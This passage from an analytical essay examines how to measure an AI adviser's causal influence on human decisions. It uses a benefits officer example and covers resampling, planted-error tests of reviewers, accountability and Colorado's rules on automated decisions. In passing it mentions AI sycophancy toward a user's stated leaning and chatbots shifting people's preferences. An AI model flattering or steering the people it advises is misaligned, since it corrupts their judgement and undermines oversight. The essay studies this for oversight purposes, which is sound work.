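Cheng and colleagues give "What should my fitness goals be?" as one example of a prompt. If the user adopts the model's answer, the model has supplied the standard by which the user will later judge its advice.

More often, the change is in the details. Kim and colleagues found that in ordinary chats, the models created 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. A user who later checks the result against all the requirements is partly checking it against ones the model created.

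Suppose a man is choosing between two jobs. One scores 8 out of 10 for pay and 4 for free time, while the other scores 5 and 9. Before he talks to a chatbot, he gives pay 80% of the weight. Afterwards he gives it 30%, and he switches from the first job to the second:

| | First job | Second job | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| His weights before the chat | 7.2 | 5.8 | −1.4 |
| His weights after the chat | 5.2 | 7.8 | +2.6 |

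The chatbot made his decision worse by his original standard but better by his final one. Measures of how much his decision changed still work, because he did switch. But measures that depend on the right answer, such as appropriate reliance and Shapley credit for accuracy, could be positive or negative depending on which standard is used.

Asking him how satisfied he is would not settle the matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, both in tasks with a right answer and in tasks that depended on their preferences. The researchers could check that accuracy had improved in the tasks with a right answer, but in the others, confidence might have risen because participants understood their preferences better or because the chat had changed those preferences.

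The most useful fix is to record a person's goals before the chat and report the result by both standards. This can't establish which standard is better, because the man may have realised something important about his life, or the chatbot may have talked him into it. The standard is easier to choose for an unemployment claim, since the law sets it and the officer's preferences should not change it.

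### Choosing what to replace

Without the AI, the officer might have asked a colleague about the resignation, or she might never have thought to ask. The choice of baseline matters even in trials with simpler tools, but a chatbot adds more possible baselines.

Without the AI's advice, a person might not have reached a decision at all. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. When correct answers earned money, the figures were 39% and 7%. The but-for test and the probability of necessity can account for this only if "no decision" counts as a possible outcome. An agency that compared only approvals and refusals would miss claims that officers would have sent to a supervisor if they had not had the advice.

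AI may also have influenced the case before it reached the decision-maker. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment in which giving patients access to a chatbot raised the share of visits with diagnostic tests by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. Taking away the doctor's AI would not have removed this effect. Likewise, an agency that withdrew its model would still receive letters that claimants had written with their own chatbots.

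Comparing the model with a specific alternative adviser avoids much of this uncertainty. The agency could randomly assign officers to consult either the model or an experienced colleague, then compare their decisions. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) call the rule that governs an adviser's replies a policy, and the average effect of using one policy rather than another is well defined. Officers can ask whatever they like, because their questions are part of how the adviser affects them.

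People seem to ask an AI and a human for different things. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a language model that was labelled as either an AI or another participant. Requests to make the decision made up 13.9% of messages to the supposed AI and 8.1% of messages to the supposed human. The models had different instructions in the two groups, though, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

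The comparison also requires each adviser to stay the same during the trial. If the company updates the model halfway through, or the model retains information from chats with earlier officers, the agency is no longer measuring the effect of one fixed adviser.

### Replacing one message

*Annie, Are You Okay?* points out that a conversational AI can elaborate, answer objections and restate its position. The officer may therefore receive several pieces of advice in one chat. To find out which of them mattered, the agency would have to change one message and leave the AI otherwise in place. Fresh and Shin define the effect of a message as:

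effect of a message = average of [Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)]

H is the conversation so far, a and a′ are two possible next messages, and Y is the outcome. H has to be the same for both messages because the earlier conversation can change what a message means. In the paper's example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange but patronising after a series of dismissive replies.

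Suppose that whenever an officer asks whether to approve a claim, the system randomly sends either a recommendation with reasons or the same facts without a recommendation. Comparing the decisions would show what the recommendation adds at that point in a conversation, but not what it adds in general, since officers who ask may be less sure of themselves than those who don't.

Researchers can also replay old conversations. Turn Surgery, the method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), replaces one of the model's messages with a neutral placeholder and has the model rewrite its later messages, while the user's messages stay the same. This shows how an early answer affected later ones, but the replay can stop making sense. If the officer's next message is "Where is that letter?" and the placeholder never mentioned a letter, the model is answering a question she would not have asked.

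A language model can also play the user after the change, as in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which tested whether rewriting one message could make a conversation about mental health less harmful. But simulated people may not behave like real ones. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports that conversations with fully simulated participants differed from human ones, and the researchers replayed single messages instead. A replay is good evidence of how the model would have responded, but the agency needs a trial with officers to learn how they would have responded.

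### A first judgement shaped by earlier use

An officer's first judgement is supposed to show what she would decide alone, but she may have used AI for a year before recording it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews evidence that using AI can change people's unaided work. In one study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began routinely using a detection system, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The system was not a language model, and because the study was observational, something else may have caused the decline.

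Earlier use can affect people differently. The same review describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, however, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain.

If people's own skills decline, the AI's measured contribution goes up. Suppose that after a year with the model, the officer would get only 70 of the 100 claims right alone, down from 75, while she and the AI together still get 87. The AI now appears to add 17 correct decisions instead of 12, and its Shapley credit rises from 23.5 to 26, even though the agency's decisions are no better than before.

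The two baselines measure different effects. Withdrawing the model tomorrow would mean 17 fewer correct decisions, but introducing it added only 12. To measure both effects, the agency would need one group of officers who lose the model for the trial and another who never had it. It should choose the second group at random before introducing the model, because officers found later who have never used AI are probably unusual in other ways.

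Even the supposedly unaided group may keep using AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people who had used AI on initial tasks were more likely to choose it for later, easy ones. If an agency takes away its model, an officer who has come to depend on it might turn to the chatbot on her phone.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the advice in the officer's chat is only one of the answers she could have received. An agency can find out how typical it was by sending the model the same prompt many times (resampling). Suppose 70 of 100 replies recommend refusing the claim and 30 recommend approving it. The officer would have approved the claim on her own, but she follows whatever the model recommends. The refusal then depended entirely on her consulting the AI, but if she had asked again, the claim would still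 have had only about a 30% chance of approval.

The but-for test for a single decision therefore has two versions, one that removes the AI and one that replaces its reply with another. Random variation in the replies is less of a problem for trials, because their results already average over the replies that officers happened to get. Resampling cannot show how the officer would have reacted to replies she never saw, though the agency could show those replies to other officers.

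A more precise method keeps the randomness fixed. One way to produce a random word is to give each candidate a score, add a random number to each score and pick the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this to ask what a model would have written if the prompt had been different but the random numbers had been the same. Here is an invented example in which the only change is to delete the officer's remark that she is inclined to approve:

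| | Score for "approve" | Score for "refuse" | Random numbers added | Totals | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With her remark | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.5 and 1.2 | "approve" |
| Without her remark | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.5 and 1.6 | "refuse" |

Deleting the remark raises the chance of "refuse" only from 60% to 69%, but it changes the word in this particular reply when the random numbers are kept the same. With new random numbers, nobody could tell whether the word changed because of the deletion or by chance.

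*Gumbel Machine* (2026) explains that the random numbers can be stored for later replays. If nobody stored them, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to draw random numbers that would have produced the observed text. Many sets of numbers fit the text, so such a replay gives a range of possible answers.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows why an investigator's choice of method matters. His example is an invented AI agent that works in four steps. One step retrieves a fact, the last acts on it, and the other two, including the first, do nothing. If the investigator redraws the first step and reruns everything after it with new randomness, the outcome changes on average as much as if they had redrawn the decisive retrieval, because the retrieval runs again too. For the same reason, replacing a "thank you" in the officer's chat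 and regenerating the rest could seem to change the advice.

With the randomness fixed, the idle steps correctly show an effect of zero. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval also shows an effect of zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the last step cancel out. A zero therefore does not prove that a step did nothing. Resampling also fails when a model gives the same answer every time, because it then shows no effect, however decisive the answer was.

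### Measuring one path

The model's recommendation led the officer to open the resignation letter, and it may also have made her defer to the model. An agency worried about deference would want to measure its effect separately from the letter's.

It could do this by controlling what officers see. Suppose it tests claims that officers are inclined to approve, each with an unopened resignation letter in the file:

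| What officers see | Share who refuse |
|---|---|
| The file, with the letter still unopened | 20% |
| The letter, opened for them, but no recommendation | 50% |
| The recommendation, with the letter hidden | 45% |
| The letter and the recommendation | 60% |

The recommendation adds 10 points if officers have read the letter and 25 if they can't read it. Both are well-defined effects along one path, but they measure different things. The letter alone adds 30 points, so the separate effects total 55, but the letter and recommendation together add only 40. Because the paths overlap, splitting the 40 points between them requires a convention such as the Shapley value.

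Mahale measures a direct effect by changing one step and keeping all later steps as they were. He warns that this can create situations that would rarely occur. In his example, the fixed step would have had the same result only one time in ten after the change. Hiding the letter has a similar drawback, since few officers would read that a claimant had resigned and then be unable to check.

### What interpretability can add

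Interpretability research studies how a model's internal calculations lead to its output. It could help detect sycophancy in particular, by showing whether the advice depended on the employer's statement or on the officer's remark that she was inclined to approve.

The simplest methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. The method in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information from the input and resamples the answer to see whether it changes. Like the but-for test, it fails when the answer is overdetermined, as when either of two documents alone would have led the model to recommend refusal. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores every word or part of a word in a prompt for its importance to the response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does something similar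 for whole sentences, but it relies on patterns in the model's past outputs and so does not establish causes.

Other methods intervene inside the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a common test in which researchers run the model on one prompt, replace the activity of one internal component with its activity from another prompt, and observe how the output changes. If the advice switches from refusal to approval, that component helped produce the refusal. But components can interact, so a complete account would have to test every combination, and 20 components have more than a million combinations. Faster methods estimate the effects from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, but these estimates can be unreliable.

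Interpretability can trace a model's advice back to the prompt, but even a perfect account of the model would not show how the advice affected the officer's decision. The model finishes its calculations before she reads the answer, so they are the same whether she acts on it or ignores it. Determining the advice's effect therefore also requires evidence about the officer.

### What stays well defined

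The measures that hold up best in conversations are those that compare two things an agency could actually do:

| Quantity | Is it well defined? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of giving officers the model | Yes | Random assignment and a stated alternative |
| Average effect of one adviser rather than another | Yes | Random assignment and advisers that stay the same |
| Effect of one message | Yes, at the points where the agency varies it | The same conversation up to that point |
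| Effect along one path | Yes, but it depends on what happens on the other paths | A way to hold the other paths fixed |
| Weight of advice and switch fraction | Only if there is a clear recommendation | A first judgement that the model has not seen |
| Improvement in the decision | Only relative to a stated goal | A goal set by law or recorded before the chat |
| AI's part in one past decision | Usually only as a range of probabilities | Trial data and records of that decision |
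| Effect of one whole conversation rather than another | In principle, but logs alone cannot reveal it | A way to assign whole conversations at random |
| AI's percentage share of a conversation's effect | No, unless people agree on a rule | A convention for dividing joint effects |

Fresh and Shin illustrate the problem of comparing whole conversations by imagining a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll makes it worse. If the troll ends up with less faith in democracy, the rude conversation may be responsible, but so may the attitudes that led him to start trading insults. Comparing the two chat logs cannot separate these explanations. An officer who argues with the model and one who accepts its first answer will likewise produce different conversations, partly because the officers already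 differed before they used it.

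## What can an overseer learn from these measures?

An agency that has officers review an AI's recommendations needs to know whether they actually do so, and so does a regulator inspecting the agency. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer overrules. The officer in the running example overrules the AI on eight claims in 100, so her override rate is 8%.

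A rate that low could mean the AI is usually right, or the officer signs most of what it produces without looking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrules a system known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. The comparison works only over many cases. If the AI errs on one claim in 100, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding no errors in 100 claims.

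Two reviewers can also have the same override rate and differ greatly in how well they review. The AI in the running example is wrong on 15 claims:

| Reviewer | Override rate | AI errors caught (of 15) | Correct recommendations overruled (of 85) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 8% | 5 | 3 | 87 |
| A colleague who gives up all her right judgements | 8% | 0 | 8 | 77 |
| Someone who signs everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 85 |

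The colleague overrules the AI as often as the officer does, but she is wrong each time, so the agency would get better decisions from someone who accepted all of the AI's output without reading the files. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not proof of good oversight and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

Edits to AI drafts are just as ambiguous. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 15% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The physician who changed the least may have been careless, or may have had good drafts and no strong views about style.

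An average can also hide decisions that nobody reviewed. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. An overseer should therefore calculate separate figures for approvals and refusals.

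### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food stamps. Ninety-four of the caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. On questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered this by about 18 percentage points, while a correct one raised it to 73%. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on the easier questions, cutting accuracy from 75% to 30%.

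The chatbots ranged from 53% to 100% accurate, but the caseworkers could not tell good ones from bad. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. An overseer tracking agreement would not have noticed a bad chatbot. Response times would not have helped much either, since the typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

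Many employers rely on human review to catch an AI's mistakes in hiring. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this kind of review with 528 people recruited online, who chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five candidates were similarly qualified, and of these, two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic.

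Without recommendations, participants showed no significant preference between white and non-white candidates. When a simulated AI recommended candidates from only one group, participants favoured that group about 85–90% of the time. Some participants moved toward the recommendations even though they rated them as poor. The candidates were similarly qualified, so no single choice was plainly wrong, and an overseer would have to compare many decisions to detect the bias.

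These participants were not professional recruiters and had only four minutes per decision, but professionals may do no better. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were equally likely to follow a fair AI and a discriminatory one, doing so in 55% of cases.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The result shows how strongly a trusted system can mislead people,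 but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Reviewers catch some errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the mistake, and the least experienced one left it in.

### Sampling first judgements

An overseer can have officers record a first judgement on each claim in a random sample before they see the AI's recommendation. The overseer can then calculate the switch fraction and, after establishing the right answers, how often officers abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation.

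The cases that matter most are rare. In the running example, the officer starts out right and the AI is wrong on only five claims in 100, so an overseer who wants 50 such cases needs 1,000 first judgements. If each judgement adds three minutes to a claim, the sample takes 50 hours of officers' time, and establishing the right answers will probably take much longer. If officers keep their correct judgement in 40 of the 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%.

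People normally move somewhat toward wrong advice, even after committing to an answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants made an initial guess, saw a language model's guess and then revised their own. They moved toward the model's guess even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Participants who also saw arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong.

The main risk is that the request changes the review, as described earlier. Some people may also stick to a first judgement because they have written it down. In the MRI study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the odds of wrongly keeping a first judgement were about seven times the odds of rightly switching, but the study can't show that writing the judgement down was the reason.

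Random sampling lets the overseer check for such effects. If officers agree with the AI on 92% of the sampled claims and 97% of the others, the request is probably changing the review, and the sample understates how much they normally follow the AI.

### Withholding advice at random

Instead of asking for first judgements, the agency can hide some recommendations at random, as in its earlier trial. Suppose the overseer expects the same agreement rates as before, 80% with the recommendation hidden and 92% with it visible. The number of claims needed to detect this difference is:

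claims in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.92 × 0.08) / (0.92 − 0.80)² ≈ 127

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. About 130 claims in each group would be enough. Smaller effects require far more data. For example, detecting a rise from 80% to 83% would take about 2,600 claims in each group. The formula assumes that claims are independent, so the agency would need more claims if it randomised officers instead.

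Withholding good advice harms claimants. The officer gets 12 more claims in 100 right with the AI, so hiding the advice on 130 claims would produce about 16 extra wrong decisions. The agency can avoid this by running the test on closed claims.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI that suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers in Colorado unemployment claims. Adjudicators rated it highly, and the questions they produced with it were better than those in the historical records. But adjudicators who worked on the same test cases without the AI did just as well. An overseer with only the ratings and the historical comparison would have credited the AI with an improvement it didn't cause.

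Withholding an AI's suggestions measures how much they sway people, but an overseer also needs to know what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random.

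When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%) if the doctor could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) if not. Doctors would have made many of the same mistakes alone, so the 57% by itself doesn't show how often they copied the AI's. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, and a reliable test for a gap of this size would need about 140 wrong suggestions in each group. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

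### Inserting known errors

The most direct test is to insert recommendations that the overseer knows are wrong and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1–4% of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such insertions at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them.

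Individual screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 insertions per screener, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 insertions and reaching 0.9 about 390. An officer who decides 100 claims a week, with one planted error in every 50, would need almost a year to see 100 planted errors.

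An overseer can find out much sooner whether someone is reading the files at all. An officer who normally catches half of the AI's errors has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row. Ten insertions for each of 10 officers would give the office's overall catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, but would be too few to rank the officers fairly.

A planted error that goes unnoticed could harm a real claimant, so the system has to stop the decision before it takes effect. When an airport screener reports a planted item, the system reveals that it was a test, and the screener examines the bag again with the item removed. Planted errors may also differ from real ones. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. A wrong date is easy to plant in a recommendation, but a subtle omission from a summary is harder to design and probably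 harder to catch.

Inserting errors can make officers more alert, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. This is an advantage if the agency inserts errors permanently. If it does so for only one month, the catch rate may overstate how carefully officers check during the rest of the year.

The ICO's *Human review* suggests a further test, "mystery shopping", in which the overseer supplies deliberately misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. This tests whether the reviewer can hold to a justified objection, which a count of overrides would not show.

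### Gaming the score

Officers who know how the agency scores them can aim for the score instead of good decisions. If the agency rewards independence, they can dissent at random, which the entropy calculation showed earns the same human share as informed dissent. If it penalises switching, they can guess what the AI will recommend and record that as their first judgement.

Rewarding officers for the number of errors they catch creates a different problem, because an officer can catch every error by overruling every recommendation. This is a practical concern, since some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the data that Buser and colleagues analysed included only hits and misses. The overseer also needs to count how often an officer overrules correct advice.

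Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Applied to reviewers, it gives:

sensitivity = z(share of AI errors caught) − z(share of correct recommendations overruled)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. The officer catches 33% of the AI's errors and overrules 3.5% of its correct recommendations, so the officer's sensitivity is −0.43 − (−1.81) = 1.38. Someone who overrules 8% of recommendations at random will on average overrule 8% of the wrong ones and 8% of the right ones, for a sensitivity of zero. Overruling more often at random doesn't raise the score. The formula is undefined when either share is exactly zero, so it needs an adjustment for small samples or for someone who accepts every recommendation.

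### When the AI should decide most cases

If the AI is much better at the task than the reviewer, a sensible reviewer will usually follow it, so a large AI contribution does not by itself show that oversight has failed. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers often failed to follow good advice. Even with chatbots that were 96–100% accurate, the caseworkers answered only 76% of questions correctly. Pressure to disagree with the chatbots more often would probably have made their answers worse.

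An overseer learns more from knowing how many of the AI's errors the reviewer catches and how many new ones the reviewer adds. The officer catches five and adds three, which raises correct decisions from 85 to 87. Suppose the agency switches to a model that gets 97 claims right, and she still catches a third of its errors and overrules 3.5% of its correct recommendations. She would then catch one error and add three or four, so the decisions would be more accurate without her review.

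An overseer may need skill and knowledge as well as independence to catch more errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regularly testing whether reviewers can find planted faults without the AI's help, because someone who can't do the task alone is unlikely to notice when the AI gets it wrong. Deferring less would not have helped the officer on the 10 claims that she and the AI both got wrong, because her own first judgement was the same as the AI's. She would have needed to know more about the law or find out more of the facts, perhaps by phoning the employer.

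## Does a measured contribution settle who is accountable?

Suppose a claimant loses her home because the officer wrongly refused her claim, and she wants someone held accountable. By the but-for test, the AI caused none of the 13 mistakes in the running example, but the test doesn't measure how much blame the officer deserves. She may not have read the resignation letter on one claim, the employer may have forged it on another, and on a third the law may have changed the week before without anyone at the agency telling her. The officer's causal contribution is the same each time, but only the failure to read the letter is clearly her fault.

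On most accounts, blame requires more than causation. It also depends on whether the person knew, or should have known, what might happen, and whether they could reasonably have acted otherwise.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin build the first of these conditions into their framework. An analyst sets up a causal model of the person, the AI and the outcome, then compares what each party did with what it would have done if it had known what it should have known. Suppose the officer believes the model misreads one scanned letter in 100, so she relies on its summary of a letter and wrongly refuses the claim. The developer's instructions give the error rate as one in five. If she should have read them, the mistake counts against her, because she would have opened the letter had she known the true rate. It counts against the agency if the agency never passed the instructions on. The AI's output and its effect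 on her are the same in both cases. Someone still has to decide what each party should have known, because that standard can't be found in a trial or chat log.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible only if she made a causal contribution, which they establish by the NESS test, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid making it. Each of the two assassins described earlier had such an opportunity, even though the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, an officer who knowingly refuses a valid claim can't excuse herself by pointing out that the AI would have led a colleague to refuse it anyway.

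Beckers (2023) also combines a causal condition with one about what the agent was aware of, but he defines them differently and wants them to apply to AI systems as well as people. He compares his account with that of Braham and van Hees and with one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Such accounts disagree about whether people should try to avoid causing a harm or try to make the harm less likely. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of getting a difficult claim wrong. If she steps aside, a colleague with a 30% chance of error will decide it. Stepping aside protects her from making the mistake but triples the risk to the claimant. For a benefits office, reducing the risk to the claimant seems the better aim, since otherwise officers could escape blame by leaving every difficult claim to the AI.

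### A small share and a large responsibility

Someone who signs everything the AI produces has a human share of zero on Douer and Meyer's entropy measure. In the running example, this person would let all 15 of the AI's errors through. If their job was to check the recommendations, their share is zero because they didn't do that job, so the low share can hardly excuse them.

In Douer and Meyer's model, even an ideal operator contributes little when the machine is much better at the task. They therefore consider it misleading to rely on broad policies of keeping a human in the loop. On this view, holding operators fully accountable would often mean blaming them for outcomes they could barely affect.

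Which view fits a reviewer depends on why her share is small. Suppose the agency plants errors in its AI's recommendations, and officers with half an hour per file catch 60% of them while equally skilled officers with three minutes catch 5%. An officer who misses an error with three minutes per file has probably done what most people would do, and the manager who set the limit is more accountable than she is. If the officer had half an hour and spent it on her phone, missing the same error is largely her own fault.

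Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will blame the officer in either case. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Pilot error was part of the explanation, but so was the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency.

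A measure of contribution can help correct this, for example by showing that nobody could have caught an error in the time allowed. It can also make the problem worse if, for instance, an agency uses the but-for test to blame the officer alone for the 10 mistakes that the AI also made.

### What Colorado asks

Some laws now attach duties to the part an AI plays in a decision, and Colorado's is among the most detailed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, credit, public benefits and several other matters, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it replaced the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination, according to the statement of purpose for the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

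An organisation that uses such a tool (a "deployer" under the law) must tell people about it in advance. If someone receives an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

To have material influence, an AI's output must be more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. Under the law, ranking, scoring and recommending count as affecting the outcome, as does anything else that meaningfully alters how someone makes the decision. That last category seems to go beyond the but-for test, since an AI can alter how an officer makes a decision without changing the decision.

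In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two possible standards for deciding whether a factor is de minimis. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, however much other factors mattered. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it was not a substantial factor, which can be shown by evidence that other information played a significantly larger role.

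Under both standards, the state would presume that an AI's output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker saw it before or during the decision (or it screened what the decision-maker saw), and the decision was consistent with it. The deployer could then rebut the presumption with evidence.

Most of the evidence on the department's lists resembles a measure described earlier:

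| What the August proposals treat as relevant | Standard | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the decision-maker saw the output before deciding | 1 | Process tracing, using timestamps |
| Whether the decision matches the output | 1 | Agreement rate |
| Whether the decision-maker's judgement was independent of the output | 1 | But-for test |
| A judgement recorded before the output was available | 1 | First judgement |
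| A fixed rule that decides the case, such as a grade cut-off | 1 | Check for overdetermination |
| Whether the decision-maker examined other evidence | 1 and 2 | Process tracing, using file records |
| Whether the other evidence supports the decision | 2 | Check for overdetermination |
| Whether the output played a significantly smaller role than the other evidence | 2 | Division of credit |
| Whether the decision-maker understands the subject | 2 | Accuracy without the AI |
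| Whether the decision-maker had authority to decide differently | 2 | None |

Authority has no matching measure because it depends on whether the person could have acted otherwise, which is a condition of blame, not an amount of influence. Comparing the output's role with that of the other evidence is the hardest item to apply. In the running example, the rules for dividing credit gave the AI between 32% and 86% of it, and the two teaching assistants who read the same chat traces could not agree on what the traces justified.

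### Forty-six refusals

The two standards can give opposite results for the same refusal. Suppose the law covers the agency the officer works for. (It applies to public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which may exclude a state agency.) The officer refuses 50 of the 100 claims, 46 of them in line with the AI's recommendation. The August presumption would apply to all 46.

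Under Standard 1, the agency could use her recorded first judgements to rebut the presumption for the 40 claims she had meant to refuse from the start. The presumption would remain for the six claims she switched to refusing, the same six refusals that the but-for test attributes to the AI.

Under Standard 2, the agency might rebut the presumption even for those six. Suppose one of them is the refusal based on the resignation letter, which the officer found after reading the AI's answer. She had analysed substantial information, the information supported the refusal, and she had the authority and knowledge to decide. These are the four kinds of evidence that Standard 2 lists, yet she would have approved the claim without the AI. The claimant could reply that a review prompted by the AI is not independent, and the proposal does not settle that argument.

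### What businesses and consumer groups wanted

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the department's choice of Standard 2 in an interim draft of October 6 but objected that the draft kept the presumption. Crenshaw argued that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the AI's conclusion on independent grounds.

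The statistical point is right. Under the but-for test, the presumption would be wrong in 40 of the officer's 46 refusals, or 87%. But without a presumption, the six claimants whose refusals did depend on the AI would need evidence that only the agency has. The agency's trial would not help them much, because it gives a probability of only 13–22% that a matching decision depended on the AI.

The case for the presumption therefore depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the agency wrongly treats a refusal as influenced by the AI, it has to send an explanation and perhaps review the claim again, whereas if it wrongly treats one as uninfluenced, the claimant may never learn that an AI recommended it. The presumption does not make the agency liable for damages. The law gives people no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its duties, usually after giving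 the organisation 60 days to fix the problem.

Other business groups wanted a narrower test. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's. The securities industry's association, SIFMA (2026), backed a strengthened version of Standard 2. It also asked the department to recognise that a tool does not materially influence a decision just by selecting cases for human review. This claim is doubtful as a general rule, because in the child-protection trial described earlier, a score seems to have helped children by directing the teams' attention.

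In July the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and two other consumer groups asked the department to close loopholes in the law. In October EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. An agency might do this under Standard 2 by documenting a thorough review of every file, whether or not the reviews changed any decisions.

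### The adopted rules

The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19. The adopted text, quoted by Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on hiring, presumes material influence if the AI produces a score, recommendation or similar output about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. According to Staney, the decision no longer has to match the output for the presumption to apply, and a decision that goes against the output counts as evidence in the deployer's favor.

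If that is right, the change broadens the presumption. It would apply to all 50 of the officer's refusals, including the four in which she rejected the AI's advice to approve, although the agency could cite that disagreement to rebut the presumption. This addresses the Chamber's complaint about correlation, but not in the way the Chamber wanted.

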